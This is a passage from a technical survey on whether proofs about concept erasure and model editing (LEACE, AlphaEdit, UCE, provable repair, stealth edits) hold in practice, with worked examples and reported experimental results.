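LEACE made the linear detector much worse, and treated collapsed lungs became harder for it to find than untreated ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, LEACE hid the tubes no better than the variant did. Some of the linear leakage in the table comes from fitting and testing on different patients. To isolate the rest, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they then attacked. A linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses, compared with about chance for the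 variant.

The same effect probably explains an odd result in the original LEACE experiments. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies, the gap between how reliably a profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158. This gap is measured within each profession, but the theorem covers only the population as a whole.

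### New samples and rounding

The developer has to estimate the true class means from a sample. LEACE makes the class means equal on the fitting sample, but they will differ slightly on a new sample from the same source. He et al. show that, for a strong concept, the squared length of this leftover difference (measured in whitened coordinates) grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of fitting examples. Halving the length therefore takes four times as many examples.

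Enough information about the concept remains after erasure to matter. Sharma and Khattar mainly study a model whose earlier layers an attacker can change, but they also measured LEACE on an unchanged image model, using pairs of classes such as cats and dogs. On images not used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier identified the correct class 58.5% to 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

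They found a much bigger failure on the fitting data itself, where the theorem applies exactly. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent was about 51% accurate, which looks like successful erasure. But ridge regression, which computes its weights from a formula, reached 83% to 96% accuracy on the same vectors when both it and the eraser used single precision (32-bit numbers). In double precision, its accuracy fell to about 51%.

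Sharma and Khattar trace this to a direction that rounding had left almost empty. Suppose that after erasure some coordinate is 0.000001 for every cat and −0.000001 for every dog. These values are too small to notice by looking at the vectors, but a classifier can multiply them by a million. The rounding errors in the previous section were harmless because only the amount left along a direction mattered there. For a classifier, what matters is the size of the signal relative to the noise, and an almost empty direction has very little noise. Coarser 16-bit formats also brought the figure back to about 51%, apparently because their larger rounding errors hid the signal.

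A linear probe that scores at chance is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem already predicts this result on the fitting data and a weak probe can miss an arithmetic error. Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting erasers in double precision and testing them with a probe that has a closed-form solution. One should also test erasers on new data.

### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

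Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing non-linear information about a concept too is intractable in general without destroying other content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing it would presumably be at least as hard as finding it.

Two methods from 2026 still make progress. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a network to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that detects both linear and non-linear relationships. With suitable settings, the measure's true value is zero only if the vectors and the concept are independent. The problem has no closed-form solution, so they alternate between training the network and rearranging its output to make the useful information easier to keep.

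Obliviator was tested against several kinds of non-linear attacker, on gender in biographies and race in social media posts. On vectors from BERT, the best earlier methods left attackers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, and Obliviator brought them close to chance. It also reduced accuracy on the task the vectors were meant to serve. The loss was greater when the method had no task labels, and greater still when the sample was skewed, for example when most of the happy posts came from one group. The loss was smaller for vectors from larger, more recent language models. These results are good evidence about the attackers tested, but there is no proof that training reached a dependence of zero.

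Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do offer a theorem. They train an encoder that turns x into an erased vector y, and a decoder that tries to rebuild x from y together with the concept's value z. If the rebuilding is perfect and y is independent of z, they prove that y retains as much information about x as any independent vector could. The argument for discrete data is short. Writing H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, the information that y carries about x is

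H(y) = H(y|z) = H(x|z) − H(x|y, z).

The first equality follows from independence, and the second holds because x determines y. If the rebuilding is perfect, the last term is zero and the expression takes its largest possible value.

This theorem is mostly about what survives erasure. It assumes independence, which implies that the concept is gone, but Simai and colleagues are clear that training is not guaranteed to achieve independence. Neither of these methods can be folded into a weight matrix, since neither map is affine, and both depend on many gradient steps. They are designed to achieve a stronger property than LEACE's, but with weaker proof that a particular eraser has it.

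Simai and colleagues also assume that the concept is independent of the other information worth keeping. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs violate this assumption because they tend to occur together. He and colleagues prove that in such cases, making the erased vectors fully independent of the tube still does not solve the subgroup problem. If the vectors carry any information about the diagnosis, they must reveal something about the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

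## Do edits built to preserve existing knowledge actually preserve it?

The theorems about removal and erasure mainly concern what an edit takes out of a model. But someone correcting a single fact needs the many other facts stored in the same matrix to stay unchanged. MEMIT penalizes changes to the outputs for preserved keys, while AlphaEdit is designed to rule them out. The proof that AlphaEdit does so is valid, but real key matrices violate its premise, and most of the protection in practice comes from something else.

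### From a penalty to a prohibition

Let the columns of K₀ be the preserved keys, and let K₁ and R stand, as before, for the new keys and the shortfall in their values. MEMIT chooses the change Δ that minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The second term is the disturbance, since the edited matrix returns (W + Δ)K₀ for the preserved keys and the original returned WK₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives

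(ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0,

and solving for Δ gives MEMIT's formula, with λK₀K₀ᵀ as the summary of the preserved keys:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This derivation treats the old outputs as correct by definition. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gets the same formula from the original derivation, which instead assumes that W already solves the least-squares equations for its old keys.

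According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), the number λ sets how much weight old associations get relative to new ones. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* uses 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX, multiplied by an average over keys. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that MEMIT preserves keys from 44 million tokens in practice. A larger λ penalizes changes to old associations more heavily, but no value of λ rules them out.

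Fang and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint. They decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, which are mutually orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the preserved keys extend along it. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

‖uᵀK₀‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0,

so u is orthogonal to every preserved key. Collect all such eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U₂ and let P = U₂U₂ᵀ. This P is the projection onto the null space of the preserved keys. It satisfies PK₀ = 0, and therefore ΔPK₀ = 0 for every Δ whatsoever. An editor who adds ΔP instead of Δ gets

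(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The penalty on K₀ is now superfluous, and AlphaEdit drops it. It minimises

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where the columns of Kₚ are the keys of earlier edits. The middle term penalises the size of the change. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. (The appendix to *AlphaEdit* argues this by calling the products in the brackets positive semidefinite, which is not quite right because they need not be symmetric. But none of their sum's eigenvalues is negative, so adding I makes every eigenvalue at least 1.)

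The theorem proves that, right after the edit, one matrix returns exactly its old output for every preserved key and every linear combination of preserved keys. It does not prove that the matrix stores the new fact. For a single new key k, the formula produces only the fraction ‖Pk‖²/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the wanted change, which is zero if k is a linear combination of preserved keys. The theorem also doesn't prove that earlier edits survive. Fang and colleagues write that their solution leaves previously updated knowledge unaffected, but the term for Kₚ is a penalty like MEMIT's.

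### When no direction is free

All of this requires K₀K₀ᵀ to have eigenvalues of exactly zero. AlphaEdit samples 100,000 facts to form K₀, and in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights each key has 14,336 coordinates. With that many keys, at least one probably has a small component along any given direction. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that K₀K₀ᵀ is typically full rank, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is zero. ΔK₀ = 0 then implies ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, and multiplying by the inverse of K₀K₀ᵀ gives Δ = 0, so only an edit that leaves the weights unchanged meets the theorem's condition.

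Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the eigenvalues are rarely zero in practice. Their code therefore treats every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero (Liu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.02). The resulting P does not satisfy PK₀ = 0.

Take the preserved keys (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Then

K₀K₀ᵀ = [[2, 0], [0, 0.02]],

and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02. The two keys point in slightly different directions and so span the whole plane, which leaves no nonzero vector orthogonal to both. If we treat 0.02 as zero, we get P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which lets the edit use the second coordinate freely. Suppose the edit should add (0, 1) to the output for the new key (1, 1). The change

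ΔP = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

does this. It also adds (0, 0.1) to the output for the first preserved key and (0, −0.1) to the output for the second. The preserved outputs were supposed to stay fixed, and each has moved by a tenth as much as the new one.

Liu and colleagues measure this leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ holds the original outputs. The leakage here is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141.

Something does survive of the theorem. If P keeps only directions with eigenvalues of at most ε, then

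‖ΔPK₀‖ ≤ √ε ‖ΔP‖.

In the example, √0.02 × 1 = 0.141, so the bound is exact. (If K₀K₀ᵀ is an average over keys and not a sum, the same inequality bounds the root-mean-square change per key.) The bound also covers a long run of edits if they all use the same P, because the sum of the changes still passes through P. An approximate null space therefore gives a guarantee, but the bound is proportional to the size of the accumulated change, which the projection does not limit.

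The approximate version has also lost its theoretical advantage over MEMIT. With the same K₀, no edit to the matrix that produces the same outputs for the new keys as MEMIT's can leak less, because its total would fall below the minimum of MEMIT's objective. In the example with λ = 1, MEMIT delivers 98% of the wanted change and leaks 0.1380, while an edit through the truncated P that delivers the same 98% leaks 0.1387. The difference is trivial here, but AlphaEdit can never leak less than MEMIT for the same success on the new keys unless the null space is real.

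### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues measured leakage in Llama 3 over 2,000 successive edits from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts such as "Lower Assam is in Romania". They tested AlphaEdit with and without the term for earlier edits. Both versions leaked more as the edits accumulated, and often leaked more than MEMIT. This result is consistent with the argument above but does not follow from it, because that argument compares single edits with equal success, not whole runs.

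AlphaEdit had nevertheless done well in its original tests. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and measured specificity on related but different prompts:

| Specificity (%) | Before editing | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-J | 83.1 | 43.4 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 89.5 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 67.9 |

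AlphaEdit was the best of these three on every model, and its scores on six general language tasks held up after 3,000 edits. A method that left other knowledge alone would have kept the numbers in the first column, but on Llama 3 AlphaEdit lost almost 22 points. This loss doesn't contradict the theorem, since nobody claims that the keys of these prompts were in K₀. But it shows that preserving the outputs for a sample of keys falls far short of preserving existing knowledge.

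The ranking also depends on the set-up. Liu and colleagues made their edits one at a time, gave MEMIT a term for earlier edits as well, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. After 5,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 95.9%, against 74.5% for MEMIT. On Llama 3 and a small Qwen3 model, AlphaEdit's efficacy was zero, while MEMIT's was 87.1% and 85.3%, respectively.

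Accounting for earlier edits matters a great deal in these experiments. This is done by adding the old keys to the matrix inside the brackets, which penalizes a new edit for changing their outputs. Suppose the weight matrix has one output, λK₀K₀ᵀ is the identity, and an edit for the key (1, 0) is followed by one for (1, 1), each with a shortfall of 1. The first change is (0.5, 0). If the second edit is computed without the old key, its change is (0.33, 0.33), and the output for the old key moves by 0.33. If the old key is included, the change is (0.2, 0.4) and the output moves by 0.2. The sum of the two changes then has a length of 0.81 instead of 0.90, so the weights also drift less overall.

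Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this last observation. The accumulated change has a smaller norm when each edit accounts for the earlier ones, provided that no two updates conflict, meaning that they have a negative inner product. The strict inequality also requires overlapping keys. For the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the same example, both rules give identical updates. By the inequality in the previous part, a smaller accumulated change gives a smaller bound on leakage. This may well explain why a term that depends only on past edits also protects unedited knowledge.

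Three alternatives to protecting the keys from earlier edits each reduced the accumulated weight change somewhat, but also noticeably reduced editing success: doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000, replacing the historical keys with random ones, and zeroing the smallest entries of each update. So it seems to matter that the protected keys are the ones earlier edits used.

BetaEdit, the paper's proposed method, keeps the null-space projector but supplements it by putting MEMIT's penalty on K₀ back into the objective. It also periodically recomputes the projector to cover past edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3, BetaEdit's efficacy was 73.2%, while every other method tested had fallen to zero. Without the restored penalty, BetaEdit's efficacy was already zero after 5,000 edits, and Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 10.0 instead of 59.0. GPT-J barely needed the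 penalty (95.9% efficacy without it, 96.6% with it), and the paper does not establish why.

Even with BetaEdit, the share of unrelated prompts that Llama 3 answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 10.2% over the 10,000 edits. The assumption that updates do not conflict is also fragile. These editors take the key at the last token of the subject, and the subject differs from one CounterFact edit to the next. When Liu and colleagues instead used the last token of the prompt, often a word like "is" that many prompts share, efficacy on Llama 3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. They expect similar failures when several edits concern the same subject.

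### Switching the projector off

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined AlphaEdit's components to see how much the projection contributes, using 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

They first examined P. At AlphaEdit's default threshold, P is almost the identity matrix, because only a few dozen directions in the layer of Llama 3 that they plot have eigenvalues above the threshold. AlphaEdit treats the other 14,000 or so as empty, although none of them is. Passing an edit through this P therefore barely changes it.

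They then removed P and kept everything else. Over most of the range of settings, efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity are almost the same as with the full method. This is striking because AlphaEdit without P contains no information about the preserved keys. It is a regression that fits the new facts and penalises both changes to earlier edits and the size of the update.

However, the paper's tables suggest that the projector helps somewhat. With the size penalty weighted at 0.001, AlphaEdit had a specificity of 74.95% on Llama 3. In a separate ablation, Yang and colleagues ran what should be the same method without the projector, at the same weight, and got 72.22%. If the two runs match in other respects, the projector raised specificity by 2.7 points, well above the variation of about 0.3 points between AlphaEdit runs with different random seeds.

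The size penalty made much more difference. When its weight was 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the run and editing collapsed. At 0.0001 the updates had large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded. This is expected in any regression with many nearly parallel keys, because telling two of them apart may require very large coefficients. Once the updates are stable, the exact penalty weight hardly matters. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by at most 1.6 points on any of three models. So the penalty mostly keeps the updates from growing out of control, and it would be misleading to describe it as a way to trade editing against preservation.

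Yang and colleagues made the projector stricter by lowering the threshold so that P would remove more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and paraphrase success fell sharply. The directions that carry old knowledge evidently also carry what the model needs to recognise the new fact. At the extreme, the theorem implies that a threshold of zero would prevent any edit, so specificity would stay at its pre-edit level.

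FisherEdit penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily, rather than protecting directions. It estimates each weight's sensitivity from the squared gradients on 1,000 MMLU questions, and it still has a closed-form solution. On Llama 3, its average score was 88.8%, against 87.7% for AlphaEdit. Over three runs with reshuffled edits, most of the advantage was in paraphrases, and specificity was about the same (73.9% and 73.8%). The mathematical justification for the penalty approximates how much the model's predictions change when an edit is very small, and does not bound the effect of an actual edit.

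These results do not fully agree with *BetaEdit*, where removing the penalty on preserved keys destroyed two of the three models. The runs differ in batch size and length (about 1,000 edits against 5,000), and small leaks have more time to add up in the longer run. Information about K₀ may plausibly be unnecessary at first and become essential later. In both studies, though, the protection comes from penalties on size, on past edits and sometimes on K₀, not from the identity ΔPK₀ = 0. Minimizing these penalties guarantees only that their total is as low as possible.

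### Removing concepts from image generators

The exact theorem is more useful when the list of things to preserve is short. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion represent each word of a prompt by a vector, and attention layers pass this vector through key and value matrices whose outputs guide the image. (These attention keys are unrelated to the stored keys above.) To remove a concept such as "cassette player", an editor changes the matrices so that the concept's vector c produces the output of a harmless substitute c\*, such as "box".

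The method in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE) does this with an objective like MEMIT's. It minimises the error on the concepts to remove plus the change on a list of concepts to preserve. An earlier method, TIME, is the special case that has no list and penalises change equally in all directions. UCE can also include this uniform penalty, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that the penalty also guarantees that the matrix in the formula has an inverse.

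Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that this optimum can disturb the concepts on the list. Let N be the matrix that the formula inverts, that is, ccᵀ plus the sum of ppᵀ over the preserved concepts p. For a single target c, UCE's change is

ΔW = (v\* − W₀c)cᵀN⁻¹,

where W₀ is the original matrix and v\* = W₀c\* is the desired output. Applying it to p and to c gives the same vector, v\* − W₀c, multiplied by cᵀN⁻¹p in one case and cᵀN⁻¹c in the other. So a preserved concept moves in the same direction as the target, and the ratio of the two movements is

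|cᵀN⁻¹p| / (cᵀN⁻¹c).

This ratio is zero only if cᵀN⁻¹p is zero. In the two-unknown problem at the start, where c = (1, 1) and the preserved keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ratio is one half, because the new output rose by 2 and each preserved output changed by 1.

Zhang and colleagues therefore require ΔWp = 0 for every concept on the list, as AlphaEdit does for keys. Let the columns of U₂ be an orthonormal basis for the directions orthogonal to all preserved concepts, and let x = U₂ᵀc be the part of the target that lies in them. The smallest change that meets the requirement and redirects the target is

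ΔW = W₀(c\* − c)xᵀU₂ᵀ / ‖x‖².

The edited matrix maps c exactly where the old one mapped c\*, because xᵀU₂ᵀc = ‖x‖². It maps each p to the same place as before, because U₂ᵀp = 0. Both results hold without any threshold, since preserving only ten or so concepts in a space with hundreds of coordinates leaves a large, exact null space. Zhang and colleagues justify preserving so few concepts by citing earlier evidence that removing a concept mostly affects closely related ones.

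If the target nearly coincides with a combination of preserved concepts, the edit must be large, which affects concepts that are not on the list. The size of ΔW is ‖W₀(c\* − c)‖/‖x‖, so if x shrinks to a tenth of its length, the change becomes ten times as large. If x is zero, the edit is impossible. The method therefore has another projection, which gives it its name. The editor can name several safe concepts instead of one substitute, and c\* is then the point in their span closest to c, which tends to make the change smaller. For long lists, the method can also drop the weakest directions of the preserved set. Zhang and colleagues prove that each preserved concept then moves by at most the size of the edit times the first singular value dropped. This is the same bound as for AlphaEdit's leakage, since a singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue.

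They tested both methods by removing ten kinds of object, one at a time, and using an image classifier to recognise the objects in newly generated pictures. The table gives averages over the ten removals.

| | Removed object still recognised (%): before | UCE | Double projection | Accuracy lost on the other nine (points): UCE | Double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.9 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
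| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.0 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| FLUX | 90.6 | 23.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

(The text of the paper gives UCE's loss on other objects in FLUX as 23.9 points, but according to its table that is the share of removed objects still recognised.)

Part of UCE's disadvantage comes from its published code rather than from least squares. The code edits only the last token of a name, so "golf ball" becomes something like "golf sphere", which the model still draws as a golf ball. When Zhang and colleagues edited all the tokens, one of UCE's two bad failures largely disappeared. But UCE still lost 16.2 points on other objects, down from 20.8, while the double projection lost only 3.3, so the constraint does seem to matter.

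Still, a theorem of exact preservation ought to give a loss of zero. In Stable Diffusion the reason it doesn't is that the matrices never see the vector p on its own. The text encoder adds a vector q for the word's position in the prompt, and the change then acts on p + q:

ΔW(p + q) = ΔWq,

which is generally not zero. The encoder's attention layers also mix in information from neighbouring words, so the vector for "church" in "an image of a church" differs from the one on the list. As with the sampled keys in language models, the theorem is true of vectors that the editor wrote down and only approximately relevant to the vectors that arise in use.

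In FLUX, a more recent image generator, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by editing the table of word embeddings, which the model uses before it adds position and context, so the preserved words should keep exactly the same vectors. The average loss was smaller, but the pictures of other objects still changed. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images, the pictures before and after the edit scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.80 for UCE. When "tench", a kind of fish, was removed, the double projection changed the other pictures slightly more than UCE did. One possible explanation is that prompts also contain words that are not on the list and so are not protected.

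Another experiment removed "cassette player" from FLUX and tested seven more kinds of object. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points with the double projection and by 4.4 with UCE. Both methods did worst on "volleyball", where accuracy fell from 39% to 35% with the double projection and to 26% with UCE. Zhang and colleagues present this as a test of concepts beyond the preserved list, but their description of the experiment suggests that at least one of the seven, "loudspeaker", was on that list.

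## Does a proof about one layer hold for the model's answers, including to reworded requests?

The edited matrix's output passes through all the later layers before the model produces the answer a user sees. An approximate guarantee about that output weakens through these layers and can become useless. An exact guarantee still holds for the answer, but only for inputs that the proof covers in full.

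### From one layer to the output

Suppose an edit moves a layer's output by at most 0.01, and each of the 20 layers after it can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 1.5. The next layer can turn 0.01 into 0.015, the one after that into 0.0225, and so on. At the output, the bound is

0.01 × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 33.

If the scores of the model's two best answers differ by 5, this bound can't rule out the edit swapping them. The bound guarantees a final change below 1 only if the edit moves the layer's output by less than about 0.0003.

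A layer can easily reach a factor of 1.5. Each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so if the contribution can change by half as much as the input, the sum can change by 1.5 times as much. The figure of 33 is a worst case that requires the change to point in the most sensitive direction at every layer. Real changes may grow much less or even shrink, but developers can find this out only by testing particular prompts.

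If an edit exactly preserves a layer's output for a prompt, the later layers receive the same vectors as before. Their weights are also unchanged, so they compute the same answer. This argument requires that no other layer is edited. An edit to a later layer could change the answer even if that layer's inputs are unchanged, so it would need its own proof for the same prompt.

The argument also requires the edited matrix to preserve its output for every key in the prompt. A prompt of eight tokens sends eight keys through the matrix, and attention layers let the last token draw on all eight results. If the list of preserved keys includes only the one at the end of the subject, the outputs for the other seven may change, and so may the answer. A long answer adds more keys, because the model feeds each token it produces back in as input.

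### Proofs about the output itself

To prove that an edit achieves a wanted change in the answer, one has to reason about the later layers too. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, do this for a whole region of inputs. One of their small examples, restricted to inputs x between 0 and 2, is the network

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at −1. Suppose y should lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5.

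The problem is hard because a weight in such a network affects both whether a unit is on and how much it outputs. If we replace the second unit with ReLU(wx − 1), where w starts at 1, the unit is off at x = 0.75. Raising w has no effect until w passes 4/3, when the unit switches on and the output begins to change. With thousands of units, a solver has to consider a huge number of on/off combinations, and the problem is NP-hard even when only one layer may change.

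Sotoudeh and Thakur make two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The second uses that on/off pattern to compute the output, and only its weights are edited. Editing the second copy doesn't change the pattern for a given input, so everything after the edited layer is linear, and the final output is a linear function of the change to that layer.

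In the example, let d be the change to the weight from x into the first unit. The outputs at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 become

−0.5 − 0.5d, −1 − d and −1 − 1.5d.

The first output is at most −0.4 only if d ≥ −0.2, and the second is at least −0.8 only if d ≤ −0.2. So d must be −0.2, which gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. Because y runs in a straight line between neighbouring points, checking these three points proves the requirement for every input from 0.5 to 1.5.

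With more input variables, the interval becomes a polytope, a region with flat sides such as a box. The method cuts the polytope into pieces on which the network is linear and imposes the requirement at every corner of every piece. These conditions are linear inequalities in the weight change, so a linear program can find the smallest change that meets them, or prove that no change to this layer of the second copy does. The version for individual input points also works with smooth activation functions, but the polytope version needs activation functions made of straight pieces.

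The repaired network has to keep both sets of weights, and the number of linear pieces limits the regions a repair can cover. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, only for a list of up to 752 individual images. For a digit classifier with 88,010 weights, they covered straight lines between clean images and foggy versions of them. The safety rule for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,350 weights applied to a five-dimensional region, but they could compute the linear pieces only on two-dimensional slices, and they repaired ten of those.

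Fine-tuning sometimes matched or beat these repairs on average. After training on points from 100 of the fog lines, the better of two fine-tuning settings reached 79.5% accuracy on other foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clean ones. Provable repair reached 62.4% with a loss of 2.4 points, or 65.5% with a loss of 5.9, depending on which layer was repaired. The other fine-tuning setting lost 31.4 points on clean digits. Only the repair guarantees results for every point on those lines, including the points between the fine-tuning samples. On the collision-avoidance network, fine-tuning caused errors on 650 of 5,466 test inputs that the network had previously got right, and the repair caused none.

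### Larger networks

Later methods avoid the second copy. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) adds linear inequalities that fix which units are on for each listed input, so the ordinary network stays on a known linear piece there. If all the corners of a region share the same on/off pattern, the network is linear on the whole region, and checking the corners is again enough. The method handles large image classifiers such as VGG19 and ResNet152, but it has to list every corner, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. A box over the collision-avoidance network's five inputs has 32, while a box around an image has far too many to list.

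Tao and Thakur's PREPARED method, from *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), bounds the output without listing the corners of the input region. For example, if an input lies between 1 and 2 and a weight w is still unknown, their product is at most v whenever v ≥ w and v ≥ 2w, whether w is positive or negative. Both conditions are linear in w. PREPARED carries such bounds through the editable layers and requires the final bounds to satisfy the specification. To keep everything linear, it changes weights only in the first editable layer and changes only the biases in the others.

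With PREPARED, Tao and Thakur edited an image classifier with 51.9 million weights so that it gave the right label for 50 foggy pictures and for every picture in a small box around each. Overall accuracy fell from 28.85% to 28.16%. Gradient fine-tuning, continued until a verifier confirmed the result, could also cover all 50 boxes, but overall accuracy fell to about 20%. They also edited a 12-layer BERT model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. That guarantee covers boxes around 66 sentences, in which each number representing the sentence can vary by up to 0.0001.

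The largest language models edited in this line of work have between one and two billion weights, but the guarantee covers each token's estimated contribution to the answer rather than the answer itself. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur edit Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B so that these contributions are close to those in a larger model. The guarantee holds only for 100 or 200 listed sentences and doesn't extend to nearby inputs. Supervised fine-tuning met at most 67% of the same constraints. *WARP* (2026) repairs an inner layer of a transformer by solving a convex problem with a safety margin for each sample, and it also guarantees only the samples it repairs.

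So there is a trade-off between the model's size and how much a proof can cover. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes verification as routine for moderately large image networks but still a major challenge for transformers.

### Why rewordings do not form a polytope

A clean picture can be made foggy through a continuous range of slightly foggy pictures, but no such range connects "The Space Needle is in" to "Where can I find the Space Needle?" The midpoint between two words' vectors is usually not a word. The two requests also differ in length, so they don't have the same number of coordinates.

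One could draw the smallest polytope around some known rewordings of equal length. Suppose, to simplify, that a single number represents each word, with "sofa" at 1, "chair" at 2 and "couch" at 3. The smallest interval containing the synonyms "sofa" and "couch" also contains "chair", for which the right answer may be different. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a polytope around a few words will seldom contain another word by accident, so it will cover only the rewordings that someone listed, plus infinitely many points that don't correspond to anything a user can type.

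It is also unclear what the list should contain. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines generality as success on every query that means the same as the original or whose answer logically depends on the edited fact. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, these queries include "Which country is the Space Needle in?" No known set of linear inequalities describes all such queries. Tao and Thakur acknowledge in their work on PREPARED that safety properties for chatbots may similarly be difficult, or even impossible, to define formally.

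A developer can still prove a guarantee for a finite list of requests. For example, ten sentence patterns and five names for the subject give 50 requests, and the repair methods can treat each as a point. A proof can also cover every possible text, which avoids having to define rewordings. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that an edit removes one skill and preserves others for all token sequences, even when the word vectors shift slightly. The exact proofs work only for small piecewise-linear models. A bounding method extends them to a standard transformer, whose attention and normalisation the exact solver can't handle.

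### How often unrelated prompts trigger an edit

A weaker guarantee is that an edit rarely affects other prompts. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves such a guarantee for edits with a built-in detector. The edit replaces one unit of an MLP layer with a unit that activates when the layer's input is close to the vector for a chosen prompt, and then adds a correction. If this detector stays off, the correction is practically zero.

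The bound has a short explanation. After normalisation we can treat the input vectors as having length one. The detector switches on when the cosine of the angle between a prompt's vector and the chosen one is at least 1 − θ. With θ = 0.005, the setting in the experiments, this means an angle of at most 5.7 degrees. Let p be the probability that a random prompt comes this close. Two independent random prompts both do so with probability p², and in that case they are within 11.5 degrees of each other. If q is the probability that two random prompts are that close, then p² ≤ q, and so

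p ≤ √q.

Sutton and colleagues state this in terms of the intrinsic dimension n of the vectors, defined as n = −1 − log₂ q. Their definition assigns a dimension of d to points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, when it uses a threshold of zero. Rewriting the bound gives

p ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2),

so every two extra dimensions halve it. If one pair of prompts in a million is close enough, n is about 18.9 and at most one prompt in a thousand triggers the edit. The intrinsic dimension is usually much lower than the number of coordinates, and tends to be highest about halfway through the model, where edits are therefore most selective.

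This theorem holds for any chosen prompt, but only for test prompts drawn from the distribution used to define q. If q is estimated from Wikipedia text, the bound doesn't cover customers who all ask about one product. Estimating q from a sample also adds statistical error. The bound covers only the detector, but replacing a unit also removes whatever the old unit did. Sutton and colleagues found that in later layers this removal caused most of the change in the model's other text. The removal can be avoided by adding the detectors in a new block.

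The theorem limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the edit will work on a reworded request. Limiting false alarms also conflicts with covering rewordings. With θ = 0.1, the detector would accept angles of up to 26 degrees and would probably catch more rewordings, but the bound would be weaker because q would count all pairs within 52 degrees. Sutton and colleagues chose a more selective detector because they want to change the response to a single prompt.

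### What happens to reworded requests

Edits without a detector, such as AlphaEdit's, can reach rewordings because a matrix acts on every key. Take the edit from the previous section,

Δ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]],

which adds 1 to the second coordinate of the output for the key (1, 1). If a rewording produces the key (1, 0.6), it adds only 0.6. Whether this is enough depends on the later layers. If they switch to the new answer at 0.5, the reworded request works, and if they need 0.8, it fails.

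The changes for two keys k and k′ differ by at most ‖Δ‖ ‖k′ − k‖, which here is 1 × 0.4. If an editor could prove that every rewording's key lies within 0.2 of the original, each rewording would receive a push of at least 0.8. But that proof would have to cover how the earlier layers process every possible rewording, which again requires defining what counts as a rewording.

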